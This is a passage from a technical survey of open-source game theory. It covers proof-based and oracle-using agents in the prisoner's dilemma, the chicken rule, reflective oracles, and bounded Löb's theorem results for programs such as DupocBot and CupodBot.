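The proof is almost the same as for Newcomb's problem. If Agent outputs C, both moves are C and World returns 2. If it outputs D, both are D and World returns 1. PA can prove both conditionals from World's code.

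Suppose PA also proved "if Agent outputs D, World returns 3", as it would if the copy cooperated anyway. Since PA also proves that World returns 1 if Agent outputs D, it would prove that Agent doesn't output D. The chicken rule would then make Agent output D, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which it can't do. For the same reason, PA can't prove "if Agent outputs C, World returns 0". The only payoffs PA can prove are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so Agent cooperates, and so does its copy.

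Agent follows the symmetry argument. It considers a different output for its whole program, which changes both moves. The proof wouldn't persuade a causal decision theorist to cooperate, but it shows that an agent can make the updateless comparison from the programs' text alone, without being told that its opponent is a copy.

Soares and Fallenstein reach the same result without a separate chicken rule. Their agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and, for each one, checks whether PA proves that C leads to it or that D does. It tries 3 first and finds no proof for either move. It then tries 2, finds a proof for C, and cooperates. Starting with the best payoff has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't cooperate, PA would also prove "if I cooperate, I get 3", and the agent would then cooperate.

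### Why Agent can't prove its own move

If PA proved "Agent outputs C", it would also prove "Agent doesn't output D", and the chicken rule would make Agent output D. So if PA is sound, it can't prove which move Agent makes, even though the previous argument shows that Agent cooperates. Both can be true because that argument assumes PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself. A stronger system could carry out the argument, and a commenter on the 2011 post suggests ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If Agent also used ZFC for its own proofs, ZFC couldn't prove what Agent would do.

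The conditionals are still provable because they don't depend on which move Agent makes. To prove "if Agent outputs D, World returns 1", the proof only needs to show what World does when given D. Since PA can't rule out either move, we can add "Agent outputs C" or "Agent outputs D" to its axioms without creating a contradiction. In each case PA proves one payoff, and Agent can compare the two. If PA could prove that Agent cooperates, it could prove any payoff for defecting.

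This is possible only because Agent uses an oracle. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, so an ordinary agent that searched through all proofs would eventually find a proof of its own move. As Nesov says, such an agent can only try to decide before it finds that proof.

### Opponents that aren't exact copies

Slepnev claimed only that the proof carries over to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, in which both players have the same program and the same payoffs. In the discussion, he judged different programs a moderately difficult problem. He thought unequal payoffs were much harder, saying "we have no foothold at all." With unequal payoffs, the two agents compare different numbers, so PA may be unable to prove that they will make the same choice.

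An objection from 2013 showed that even a small difference between the programs can prevent cooperation. The instructions for step 1 don't say which action to check first. Suppose Row's agent first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't play D, Column's first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't play C, and the two are otherwise identical. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so each agent's first check would succeed. Row's agent would play D, Column's would play C, and Row would get 3. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that Row's agent would get 1 by defecting.

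These agents' moves also depend only on what PA proves, so we can use the stage-by-stage calculation for modal agents to work out what happens next. As before, a statement counts as provable at a stage if it was true at every earlier stage. A dash means that an agent has broken down in step 2.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical agents that check C first | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
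| One agent checks D first, the other checks C first | D, C | C, D | D, D | –, – |
| An agent that checks C first, and FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D | –, D |

In the second row, each agent gets 3 at the stage where it defects alone and 0 at the stage where it cooperates alone. At stage 2, PA therefore seems to prove that defecting brings 3, so both agents defect, but they get only 1 each. No single payoff for defecting fits all the stages, so neither agent can find one, and both break down. An unimportant difference in wording stops two agents with the same aims from cooperating, just as an extra space does for CliqueBot. An agent could instead look through all theorems in a fixed order and apply the chicken rule to the first one that rules out an action, but the same problem could arise if the two agents used different orders.

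The last row shows that the chicken rule can also prevent cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and the chicken rule prevents PA from proving this, so FairBot defects. PA can't prove that FairBot's search fails, so Agent finds no definite payoff for defecting and breaks down. Even if a breakdown counted as D, each player would get only 1, whereas a second FairBot in Agent's place would get 2.

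One reader asked about an opponent that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev argued that Agent would break down and the opponent would defect, but withdrew the argument when the reader found a mistake in it. They didn't settle what would happen.

Slepnev suggests that the problems in which Agent doesn't break down roughly correspond to "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action. He says he has no strong argument for this. He counts "agent simulates predictor" and the prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs among the slightly unfair problems that the agent can't yet handle.

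All of these results also depend on the proof system being sound, which the system can't establish for itself. The assumption remains without the oracle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also makes it, though it uses searches with a length limit instead.

### Is the chicken rule a good solution?

Benson-Tilsen argues that some form of the chicken rule is unavoidable for agents that go through a list of possible payoffs for each action. Suppose every list starts with the highest possible payoff. If PA proved that the agent doesn't do a, the agent would record this payoff for a, making a look as good as any action could. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, and the agent always gets the best available payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other choice of first entries guarantees this in every problem. The proof covers only this simple class of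 agents, so it is limited evidence about agents in general.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. In an obvious version, the agent would immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only give the action an infinitesimal probability.

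Uncertainty alone doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is almost sure it will go left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would also be insane and many other things would go wrong. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent, and it always goes left for this bad reason. An agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results, but it would learn only what happens when it acts unpredictably. An applicant for a security guard job might get away with a single random theft that the interviewer couldn't foresee, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't be hired if the interviewer could read their source code.

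Another idea is to distinguish genuine conditionals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. A reader of the 2011 post suggested treating "if P, then Q" as spurious if PA has a shorter proof that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that one could defeat the test by altering the formal system so that some proofs became longer. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a case that doesn't need such tampering:

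```
World:
    if Agent does 1: return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    if Agent does 2: return 5

Agent:
    if PA proves "if Agent does 1, World returns 10": do 1
    otherwise: do 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems that action 1 would bring 10. But PA proves that it would bring 0:

1. Suppose Agent does 1. Then PA must prove "if Agent does 1, World returns 10", which amounts to "if Agent does 1, PA is consistent".
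2. PA can also prove that Agent does 1, because it can check the proof that Agent relied on.
3. PA therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent, so World returns 0.

Agent does 2 and gets 5. PA can't prove that Agent doesn't do 1, because that would require proving that Agent's search fails. The misleading conditional has a short proof, while PA has no proof that its first half is false, so the conditional isn't spurious by the suggested test, or in the way that "if I take one box, I get 0" was. This means that even if an agent's move is unprovable, PA's conditionals may not describe what would intuitively have happened if the agent had acted differently.

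The method is also unreliable for judging what other programs should have done. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that can choose High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. PA can prove that the program doesn't choose Med, so PA also proves "if the program chooses Med, it gets 3". An agent that looked for the best payoff and checked Med first would wrongly conclude that Med was the program's best choice.

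### Replacing the program with a formula

Since no one can run an oracle-using agent, we can also define it directly as a formula of arithmetic. The formula specifies the agent's move in terms of what PA proves about the formula itself, using the diagonal lemma for the self-reference. A two-move version first applies the chicken rule. If the rule doesn't apply, the agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating gives a better payoff, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with a copy of itself, provided that PA+1 is consistent. This version makes explicit that the agent is a mathematical definition that no one could compute. But it doesn't help with unlike opponents, and defaulting to D introduces an asymmetry between C and D that the 2011 agent doesn't have.

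*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate oracle-using programs into modal logic, which lets us calculate what they would do. Suppose World returns 10 if Agent does action 1, and 5 otherwise. Agent does action 1 if PA proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise does action 2. Let A stand for "Agent does action 1" and U for "World returns 10".

1. From Agent's code, A is equivalent to □(A → U).
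2. From World's code, U is equivalent to A.
3. Substituting A for U, A is equivalent to □(A → A).
4. PA proves A → A, so A is true. Agent does action 1 and gets 10.

The translation works as long as Agent refers to World only in queries about what PA proves, but World may run Agent. An ordinary program can then compute the result, as it can for a match between modal agents.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), developed a modal version of the agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. It lists every provable statement of the form "if I do a, the outcome is o" and takes the action with the best outcome on the list. It has no separate chicken rule, but a commenter notes that a version of the rule is built in. If PA proved that the agent doesn't do a, it would also prove that a leads to the best possible outcome, so the agent's rule would favor a.

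The agent may still prove some spurious counterfactuals. In the example above, PA proves that Agent does action 1, so it also proves "if Agent does action 2, World returns 10". This is harmless because Agent already gets 10. An agent's move can therefore be provable, as long as the agent avoids spurious counterfactuals that would lead it to a worse action.

### Doing without the oracle

Nesov's finite version replaces the oracle with a limited search. In Newcomb's problem, the two genuine conditionals have proofs that depend only on World's code. If we know that neither proof is longer than L, an agent that tries proofs in order of length will find both by the time it has checked all proofs up to that length, so it only needs to avoid predicting its own move before then.

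The agent therefore applies the chicken rule to a limited set of proofs. If it could find a spurious proof no longer than L, such as a proof of "if I take one box, I get 0", combining it with the genuine proof would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. If L is 1,000 symbols, it might have 2,100. The agent first searches all proofs up to this longer limit and does the opposite of any prediction it finds about its own action. If PA is sound, the search finds no such prediction, so no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer exists. The agent then finds the genuine conditionals and takes one box.

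The same method works for the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, but the programmer has to know L before writing the agent. A reader of Nesov's post pointed out that the limit on the chicken rule is part of the agent's code, so raising it might also lengthen the proofs it is supposed to cover. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the genuine proofs never refer to the agent's code. Nesov agreed that it could happen in other problems, where the programmer would need a value of L that still held after the limit was raised.

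In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent sets its own limit on proof length. It searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, and takes L to be the length of the longest of these proofs. It then checks all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ. If one proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best proved payoff. If one of the original proofs was spurious, the second search should be long enough to find the genuine proof too, and hence the contradiction.

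The agent no longer needs to know L in advance, but it can still go wrong if a genuine proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one. The second search would also be too slow to run in practice, because even if L were only 100 symbols, it would cover proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

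## Can an oracle answer questions about programs that consult it?

Two players who both consult a halting oracle can't rely on it to predict each other. Nor could a better oracle correctly answer yes or no to "Does this program output C?" for every program that consults it, because one of those programs could use the diagonal step:

```
ContraryBot:
    ask the oracle whether ContraryBot outputs C
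    if the answer is yes: output D
    if the answer is no: output C
```

Either answer makes itself false.

Players can run into the same problem without trying to be contrary. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is possible, because whoever was about to lose would switch.

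### Random answers at the threshold

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by asking about probabilities and letting the oracle sometimes answer at random. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs C with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if its answers follow these rules:

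| M's actual probability of outputting C | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always yes |
| Below p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, with any probabilities |

Suppose ContraryBot asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting C is greater than 1/2, then outputs D if the answer is yes and C if the answer is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and ContraryBot would never output C. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and ContraryBot would always output C. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, so the oracle has to answer yes half the time. If ContraryBot asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, it would output C 30% of the time and the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time.

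A program can estimate an opponent's probability closely even though the oracle answers randomly when the probability equals the threshold. It can ask whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to about 0.001. If a threshold equals the probability, either answer leaves the probability at the edge of the remaining range.

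The oracle answers each query independently, even if two queries are identical. Otherwise, a player in matching pennies could repeat the opponent's query, learn the opponent's random choice, and win every time.

These rules assume that M is certain to stop. If M might run forever, the oracle must answer yes when M outputs C with probability greater than p, and no when M outputs D with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M outputs C with probability 0.3, outputs D with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. In a stricter version that later papers use, the oracle answers as if M's probability of outputting C were a single value in this gap.

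### Why a reflective oracle exists

It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy these rules for every program at once, since each answer may affect many programs and each program may affect many answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists with a fixed-point argument. Imagine an infinite list that gives the chance of a yes for every query and the chance of outputting C for every program. Any such list can be revised in two ways:

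- Work out each program's chance of outputting C from its next step and the chances on the old list.
- Set each query's chance of a yes to 1 if the program's old chance was above the threshold, to 0 if it was below, and to anything from 0 to 1 if it was equal.

A list describes a reflective oracle if this revision can leave it unchanged. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that the permitted revisions of any list form a set without gaps, and that this set not change too abruptly as the list changes.

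ContraryBot shows why the random answers are necessary. Let a be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so ContraryBot outputs C with probability 1 − a. The revised value of a is 1 if a is below 1/2, and 0 if a is above 1/2. A graph of the revised value would jump from 1 to 0 at a = 1/2 without meeting the line where the old and revised values are equal. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at that point fills in the jump, so the graph crosses the line at 1/2.

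### Players who maximise their expected payoff

A player can use a reflective oracle to choose the move with the higher expected payoff. First rescale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let u(C) and u(D) be the player's average payoffs from the two moves. The player writes a test program that outputs C with probability

(u(C) − u(D) + 1)/2.

The test program plays out the game against the opponent's program. It outputs C with probability above 1/2 if C is better and below 1/2 if D is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and cooperates if the answer is yes. If the opponent's program chooses in the same way, it makes one query and stops, so there is no infinite regress.

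In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the second player chooses heads with probability h, the first player's test program also outputs heads with probability h. The first player therefore chooses heads if h is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse, choosing tails if the first player's probability of heads is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. Their choices are consistent only if both choose heads exactly half the time. The random choice comes from the oracle, so neither player's program tosses a coin to choose its move.

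Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that if every player chooses this way, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game exactly when the oracle follows the rules for their queries. Every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria, the players' behaviour depends on which oracle they have.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, so these players always defect. With the standard payoffs divided by 3, D is better than C by 1/3 whatever the opponent does. The test program outputs C with probability 1/3, so the oracle answers no and the player defects. The players defect even if they are exact copies and each can query the other's probability of cooperating. The test program changes only the player's own move, not the opponent's program, which is how a causal decision theorist compares actions.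 The oracle removes the infinite regress, but predicting the opponent doesn't change what these players do, just as it didn't for BestReplyBot.

### Copying the opponent's probability

A program could instead copy the opponent's probability of cooperating. It could draw a random number between 0 and 1, query the oracle repeatedly to determine whether the opponent's probability was higher, and cooperate if it was. If Row and Column both use this method and cooperate with probabilities x and y, the only constraint is that x = y.

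Any probability of cooperation x satisfies this, as long as both players share it. Both could always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate 37% of the time, and each would average 1 + x. MimicBot's instructions also don't determine the outcome, but two MimicBots playing each other never stop. Here both programs stop, and the oracle they use determines x.

Jessica Taylor, one of the authors of the 2015 paper, described a program called NicerBot that settles the matter:

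```
NicerBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε: output C
    otherwise: cooperate with the same probability as the opponent
```

If two NicerBots both cooperate with probability x, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)x.

Subtracting (1 − ε)x from both sides gives εx = ε, so x = 1. The result holds even without assuming that the two probabilities are equal, because Row's chance of defecting is 1 − ε times Column's, and Column's is 1 − ε times Row's, so each must be zero. Both players therefore always cooperate, whichever reflective oracle they use. Only one of them has to have the extra chance of cooperating, so NicerBot also always cooperates with a program that just copies its opponent's move. Against DefectBot, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε.

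NicerBot is essentially εGroundedFairBot with an oracle in place of simulation, and Oesterheld acknowledges Taylor's description in a footnote to the 2018 paper. Unlike εGroundedFairBot, NicerBot would stop even without the ε step, which it needs only to rule out the other consistent values.

The outcome can be sensitive to small differences between the programs. Suppose that, to gain a little, Column cooperates with a probability 0.01 below Row's, or never if Row's is already below 0.01. If Row simply copies Column's probability, the only consistent outcome is that both always defect. NicerBot limits the damage, as this table shows.

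| Row's program | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Column's probability | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| NicerBot with ε = 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| NicerBot with ε = 0.05 | 81% | 80% | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| NicerBot with ε = 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 1.89 | 1.92 |

Column would have averaged 2 against NicerBot by copying Row exactly, so undercutting lowers its average for every ε in the table. Against a program that simply copies, exact copying would have given Column between 1 and 2, depending on the oracle, so undercutting gains nothing there either. A larger ε makes NicerBot more tolerant of such opponents, but also lets DefectBot exploit it more.

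### Looking for better outcomes

The online post *reflective oracles and superationality* tries to find a program that reaches good outcomes in general. Its first program asks the oracle how likely each player is to make each move. If small changes by both players would make both better off, the program shifts its own probabilities slightly in that direction. Otherwise, it plays the probabilities the oracle reported. The oracle's report has to be accurate, so it can't describe an outcome that the program would then move away from. The only consistent outcomes are therefore those that no pair of small changes would improve for both players.

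This program cooperates with DefectBot, because both players could improve on mutual defection. A second version almost always defects against DefectBot, because it defects whenever its predicted payoff is clearly below what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of this version reach an outcome that can't be improved for both, but it may be unequal. With the standard payoffs, they could get 2 each, or one could get 2.5 and the other 1.

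A program could try to do better by defecting whenever it expects less than 2. But two copies of it may then both defect, since a prediction of mutual defection would be correct. The post suggests that each program should instead accept a range of outcomes. Two programs cooperate if their ranges overlap, but two that both insist on a large enough share defect against each other. The post concludes that doing better against some opponents seems to mean doing worse against others.

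These programs can also miss good outcomes because they search only for small improvements. In a stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3, and a player who hunts stag gets more than 3 if the other does too, but nothing otherwise. If both are hunting hare, adding a small chance of hunting stag lowers their expected payoffs, so the programs may keep hunting hare. The programs also need a shared source of randomness in games where the best outcomes require coordinated random choices.

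One could choose the oracle instead of changing the program. An oracle that always picked the best consistent outcome would make two copying programs cooperate. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, thinks that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not yet studied the idea. Such an oracle is hard to define. Suppose it must pick an outcome that can't be improved for one player without harming another. If a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve long sentences counts as a player, every outcome passes this test, because whatever helps the prisoners harms the jailer. The definition therefore has to exclude onlookers whose choices don't affect the game. Even with that fix, a better oracle can't help players who always make the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma, because they have only one consistent outcome.

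Those players would have to compare their moves differently. Each could ask what would happen if the oracle's answer to the player's own query changed wherever that query came up. An exact copy makes the same query, so a yes makes both players cooperate and a no makes both defect. The player therefore compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates, as an updateless agent would. But a copy with slightly different wording makes a different query. The imagined change doesn't affect that query, so the player defects against the copy. The changed oracle may also no longer be reflective, because other programs' behaviour may not fit the new answer.

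*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes an evidential approach instead. Its agents predict their own moves as well as everyone else's, so they can learn that similar agents tend to act alike. An agent facing its twin treats its own cooperation as evidence that the twin will cooperate, so it cooperates. It doesn't need to read the twin's code or recognise the twin as identical. The agents start with a preference for simpler explanations, which favours worlds whose agents resemble each other because those worlds are simpler to describe.

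This approach has trouble if the agent becomes nearly certain of its own move, because it then has little basis for predicting what would follow from the other move. Wyeth notes that the other move's probability never falls to zero in this kind of model, so the calculation is always defined, but leaves open what happens when that probability gets very close to zero.

### How far can a computer get?

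The existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, and no ordinary program can be one. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates for each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although we can't in general tell how close the current estimate is.

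Their algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it considers only the first k queries on a fixed list and only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so there are finitely many possible sets of answers. The algorithm tests each set by running the programs the queries ask about for k steps and checking that no answer has broken the rules so far. When a set passes, the algorithm tries to extend it to stage k + 1, and backtracks if it reaches a dead end. Since a full reflective oracle exists, at least one path never reaches a dead end.

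*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to programs with more than two possible outputs. It also shows that programs with a reflective oracle can play a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, including long games with many players. However, not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, because some of an oracle's answers about programs that never stop can be arbitrary, and those answers could encode information that no computer could approximate.

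That freedom also explains why a reflective oracle can't generally replace a halting oracle. Suppose we test whether a program stops by writing a second program that runs it and then outputs C, and asking the oracle whether the second program outputs C. If the first program stops, the oracle must answer yes. If it runs forever, the second program outputs nothing and the oracle may answer either way, so a yes doesn't show that the first program stops. Leike and colleagues prove that no method works with every reflective oracle. A search for a proof can also run forever, so FairBot can't rely on a reflective oracle to determine that no proof of cooperation exists.

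| Question | Halting oracle | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Does this ordinary program ever stop? | Always correct | A yes may be wrong |
| Does PA prove this statement? | Always correct | A yes may be wrong |
| How likely is C from a program that uses the same oracle and is certain to stop? | No general answer | Correct to any precision |

The halting oracle is in one sense more powerful than Leike and colleagues' reflective oracle, because a program with a halting oracle could calculate the reflective oracle's answers to any precision. But those answers would be about programs that use the reflective oracle, so a player couldn't use them to determine what an opponent with a halting oracle would do.

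Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a similar gap in prediction. No deterministic oracle can compute the best general predictor of the programs that use it. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also makes new programs possible, and predicting those requires a still stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the programs that use the oracle.

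For a small enough problem, an ordinary computer can find the oracle's answers exactly or approximate them closely. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the problem into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the answers, provided the programs make only a limited number of queries, all from a finite list. Finding an equilibrium may take far more computation than running the players' programs.

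The players also need to use the same oracle. If two people want to meet at one of two places, one reflective oracle may send both to the first and another may send both to the second. Players who consulted different oracles could miss each other, even though each made the best reply to what their own oracle predicted. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for players in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

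## What remains when proof search is finite?

Without an oracle, a program can't wait to learn that no proof exists. At some point it has to stop searching and choose a move. DupocBot stops once it has checked every proof up to a fixed length k:

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
    "the opponent outputs C on reading my text": output C
    otherwise: output D
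```

DupocBot always halts, because it searches only the finitely many strings of at most k characters. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable, but its move depends on k. With a limit of 10 characters, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short. Critch and colleagues estimate that, in any reasonable proof language, a billion characters (about 200,000 pages) would be more than enough to prove the equally simple claim that DefectBot defects.

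### Why DupocBot seems bound to defect against itself

When two copies of DupocBot(k) meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end, as with two FairBots. No text of k characters could contain an endless chain, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

Critch and colleagues describe two other ways people reach the same answer. Some try to reduce the problem to smaller limits, as one might work back from the last round of a repeated game. But a DupocBot with a limit of 1,000 searches for a proof about an opponent whose limit is also 1,000, so the limit never gets smaller. Others see that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the instructions and conclude that nothing can settle which occurs. But the programs are deterministic and must output something, and they output D if no short proof settles the matter.

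All of this reasoning takes for granted that no short proof of cooperation exists.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, showed that such a proof does exist once k is large enough. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and let f be an increasing function that a program can compute. Critch and colleagues use the theorem in this form:

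*Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k above k₂.*

The theorem has several conditions:

- For large k, f(k) must exceed some fixed multiple of log k. A statement about k has to contain k, and writing k down takes about log k characters.
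- The proof system must be able to express every computable function, write k in about log k characters, and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- Given any proof of n characters, the system must be able to show in at most e·n characters that the proof is valid, where e is a constant. Critch's original theorem allows this check to cost more, with a stricter condition on f.

To apply the theorem to DupocBot, let f(k) = k. If "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, so the statement is true. This implication follows from the code, and the system can prove it for every k with a single proof. By the theorem, DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above the threshold.

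The proof fits within the limit because it hardly grows with k. The general statement, "for every k above k₂, DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", has one proof of fixed length, and substituting a particular k gives the proof for that case. If the general proof took 50,000 characters, say, the proof for k = 1,000,000 would need only a little more to write out the seven digits wherever they occur, while the limit would be a million characters.

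The proof of the bounded version uses a self-referring sentence to avoid an endless regress, as the proof of Löb's theorem does, but it also requires counting the length of each step. The bounded theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

The two players don't need to choose the same limit. According to Critch (2016), an earlier version of the same paper, two such programs with limits m and n cooperate whenever both limits are above a common threshold. The programs in that version also search for longer when the opponent's code is longer, which makes sense because a proof about the opponent has to refer to that code. Proof search has an advantage over simulation here, because a program can't finish simulating an opponent that runs for longer than it does. A DupocBot with a limit of a million can still prove that one with a limit of a billion will cooperate, without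 following its search.

### How long the search takes

The search is finite, but trying every string in turn would take far too long. The example code in Critch and colleagues' paper uses 100 printable characters, so a limit of k characters leaves about 100ᵏ strings to check. For k = 50, that is about 10¹⁰⁰ strings.

The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, though. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Their programmers would need to know a good deal about each other's code to arrange this, so a practical DupocBot would need the sort of guided search that proof assistants use. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but leave open how much their code could differ. A good search order doesn't speed up defection, because a program can't output D until it has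 ruled out every candidate proof.

### CupodBot and other surprises

CupodBot, the program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD, reverses DupocBot's rule:

```
CupodBot(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
    "the opponent outputs D on reading my text": output D
    otherwise: output C
```

With a limit of 10, CupodBot finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

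By the bounded theorem, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other once the search limit k is above some threshold. With k = 10, both searches would fail and both copies would cooperate. Raising k past that threshold therefore lowers each CupodBot's payoff against its copy from 2 to 1, while raising k enough for two DupocBots increases each one's payoff from 1 to 2.

CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also works when proofs are limited to k characters. When it meets DupocBot, let p[k] be "both programs cooperate" and let f(k) be k/2. Adding a few lines, say c characters, turns a proof of p[k] into a proof of the conditional that CIMCIC searches for, or of the statement about CIMCIC that DupocBot searches for. If the proof of p[k] has at most k/2 characters and k is at least 2c, both longer proofs fit within the limit, so both programs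 cooperate. The theorem then guarantees cooperation for every k above some threshold.

The 2022 paper also introduces DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It defects if it proves "if I output C, the opponent outputs D", and is meant to prevent exploitation.

| Pair (same large limit) | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | C | C |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | C | C |
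| DupocBot and CIMCIC | C | C |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | D | D |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | D | D |
| CupodBot and DIMCID | D | D |

The results extend to programs that randomise their moves. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If two copies have a large proof-search limit, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, that is at least 90%, or 90.25% with independent choices.

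### Exchanging C and D in every proof

Critch and colleagues couldn't settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, its mirror image. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, settles the question for a proof system that treats C and D alike.

The system, called S, has three parts:

- **Language:** the language of arithmetic, plus two constants that stand for the moves C and D.
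- **Axioms:** the axioms of PA, plus one about the moves, "either C is 0 and D is 1, or C is 1 and D is 0". The same axiom with C and D exchanged is also included.
- **Proofs:** ordinary logical derivations. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one.

Exchanging C and D throughout any proof in S gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length. The axioms of PA don't contain C or D, so they stay the same. The axiom about the moves becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic work the same way whichever constant appears.

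S refers to a program by a code number, which doesn't change when the constants C and D are exchanged. A statement about DupocBot would therefore still be about DupocBot after the exchange, with only the move changed. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by giving a program and its mirror image the same code number, the smaller of their two codes. Each program's name also contains C and D, in an order that shows which of the two programs it refers to. Exchanging the constants then turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's, so "CupodBot outputs D on reading DupocBot's text" becomes "DupocBot outputs C on reading CupodBot's text".

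The mirror image of a program p, written p*, is p with C and D exchanged everywhere in its code, including in the statements it tries to prove.

1. If p searches for a proof of some statement, p* searches for a proof of the exchanged statement with the same limit. The two searches succeed or fail together.
2. So if we replace both players' programs with their mirror images, both players' moves are reversed.
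3. Suppose p outputs a against p*, and p* outputs b against p. Replacing both programs with their mirror images only makes them trade places, because the mirror image of p* is p. By step 2, p* must output the opposite of a.
4. So b is the opposite of a, and a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves.

CupodBot(k) is the mirror image of DupocBot(k), so exactly one of them cooperates. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

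This result holds for every k, whereas the results that use Löb's theorem hold only above some threshold. It is easy to check when the limit is tiny, because both searches fail and each program makes its default move. The proof requires equal limits, because DupocBot(1,000) is not the mirror image of CupodBot(2,000). It also requires a system as even-handed as S, and Critch and colleagues did not specify theirs.

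### Checking the proofs by computer

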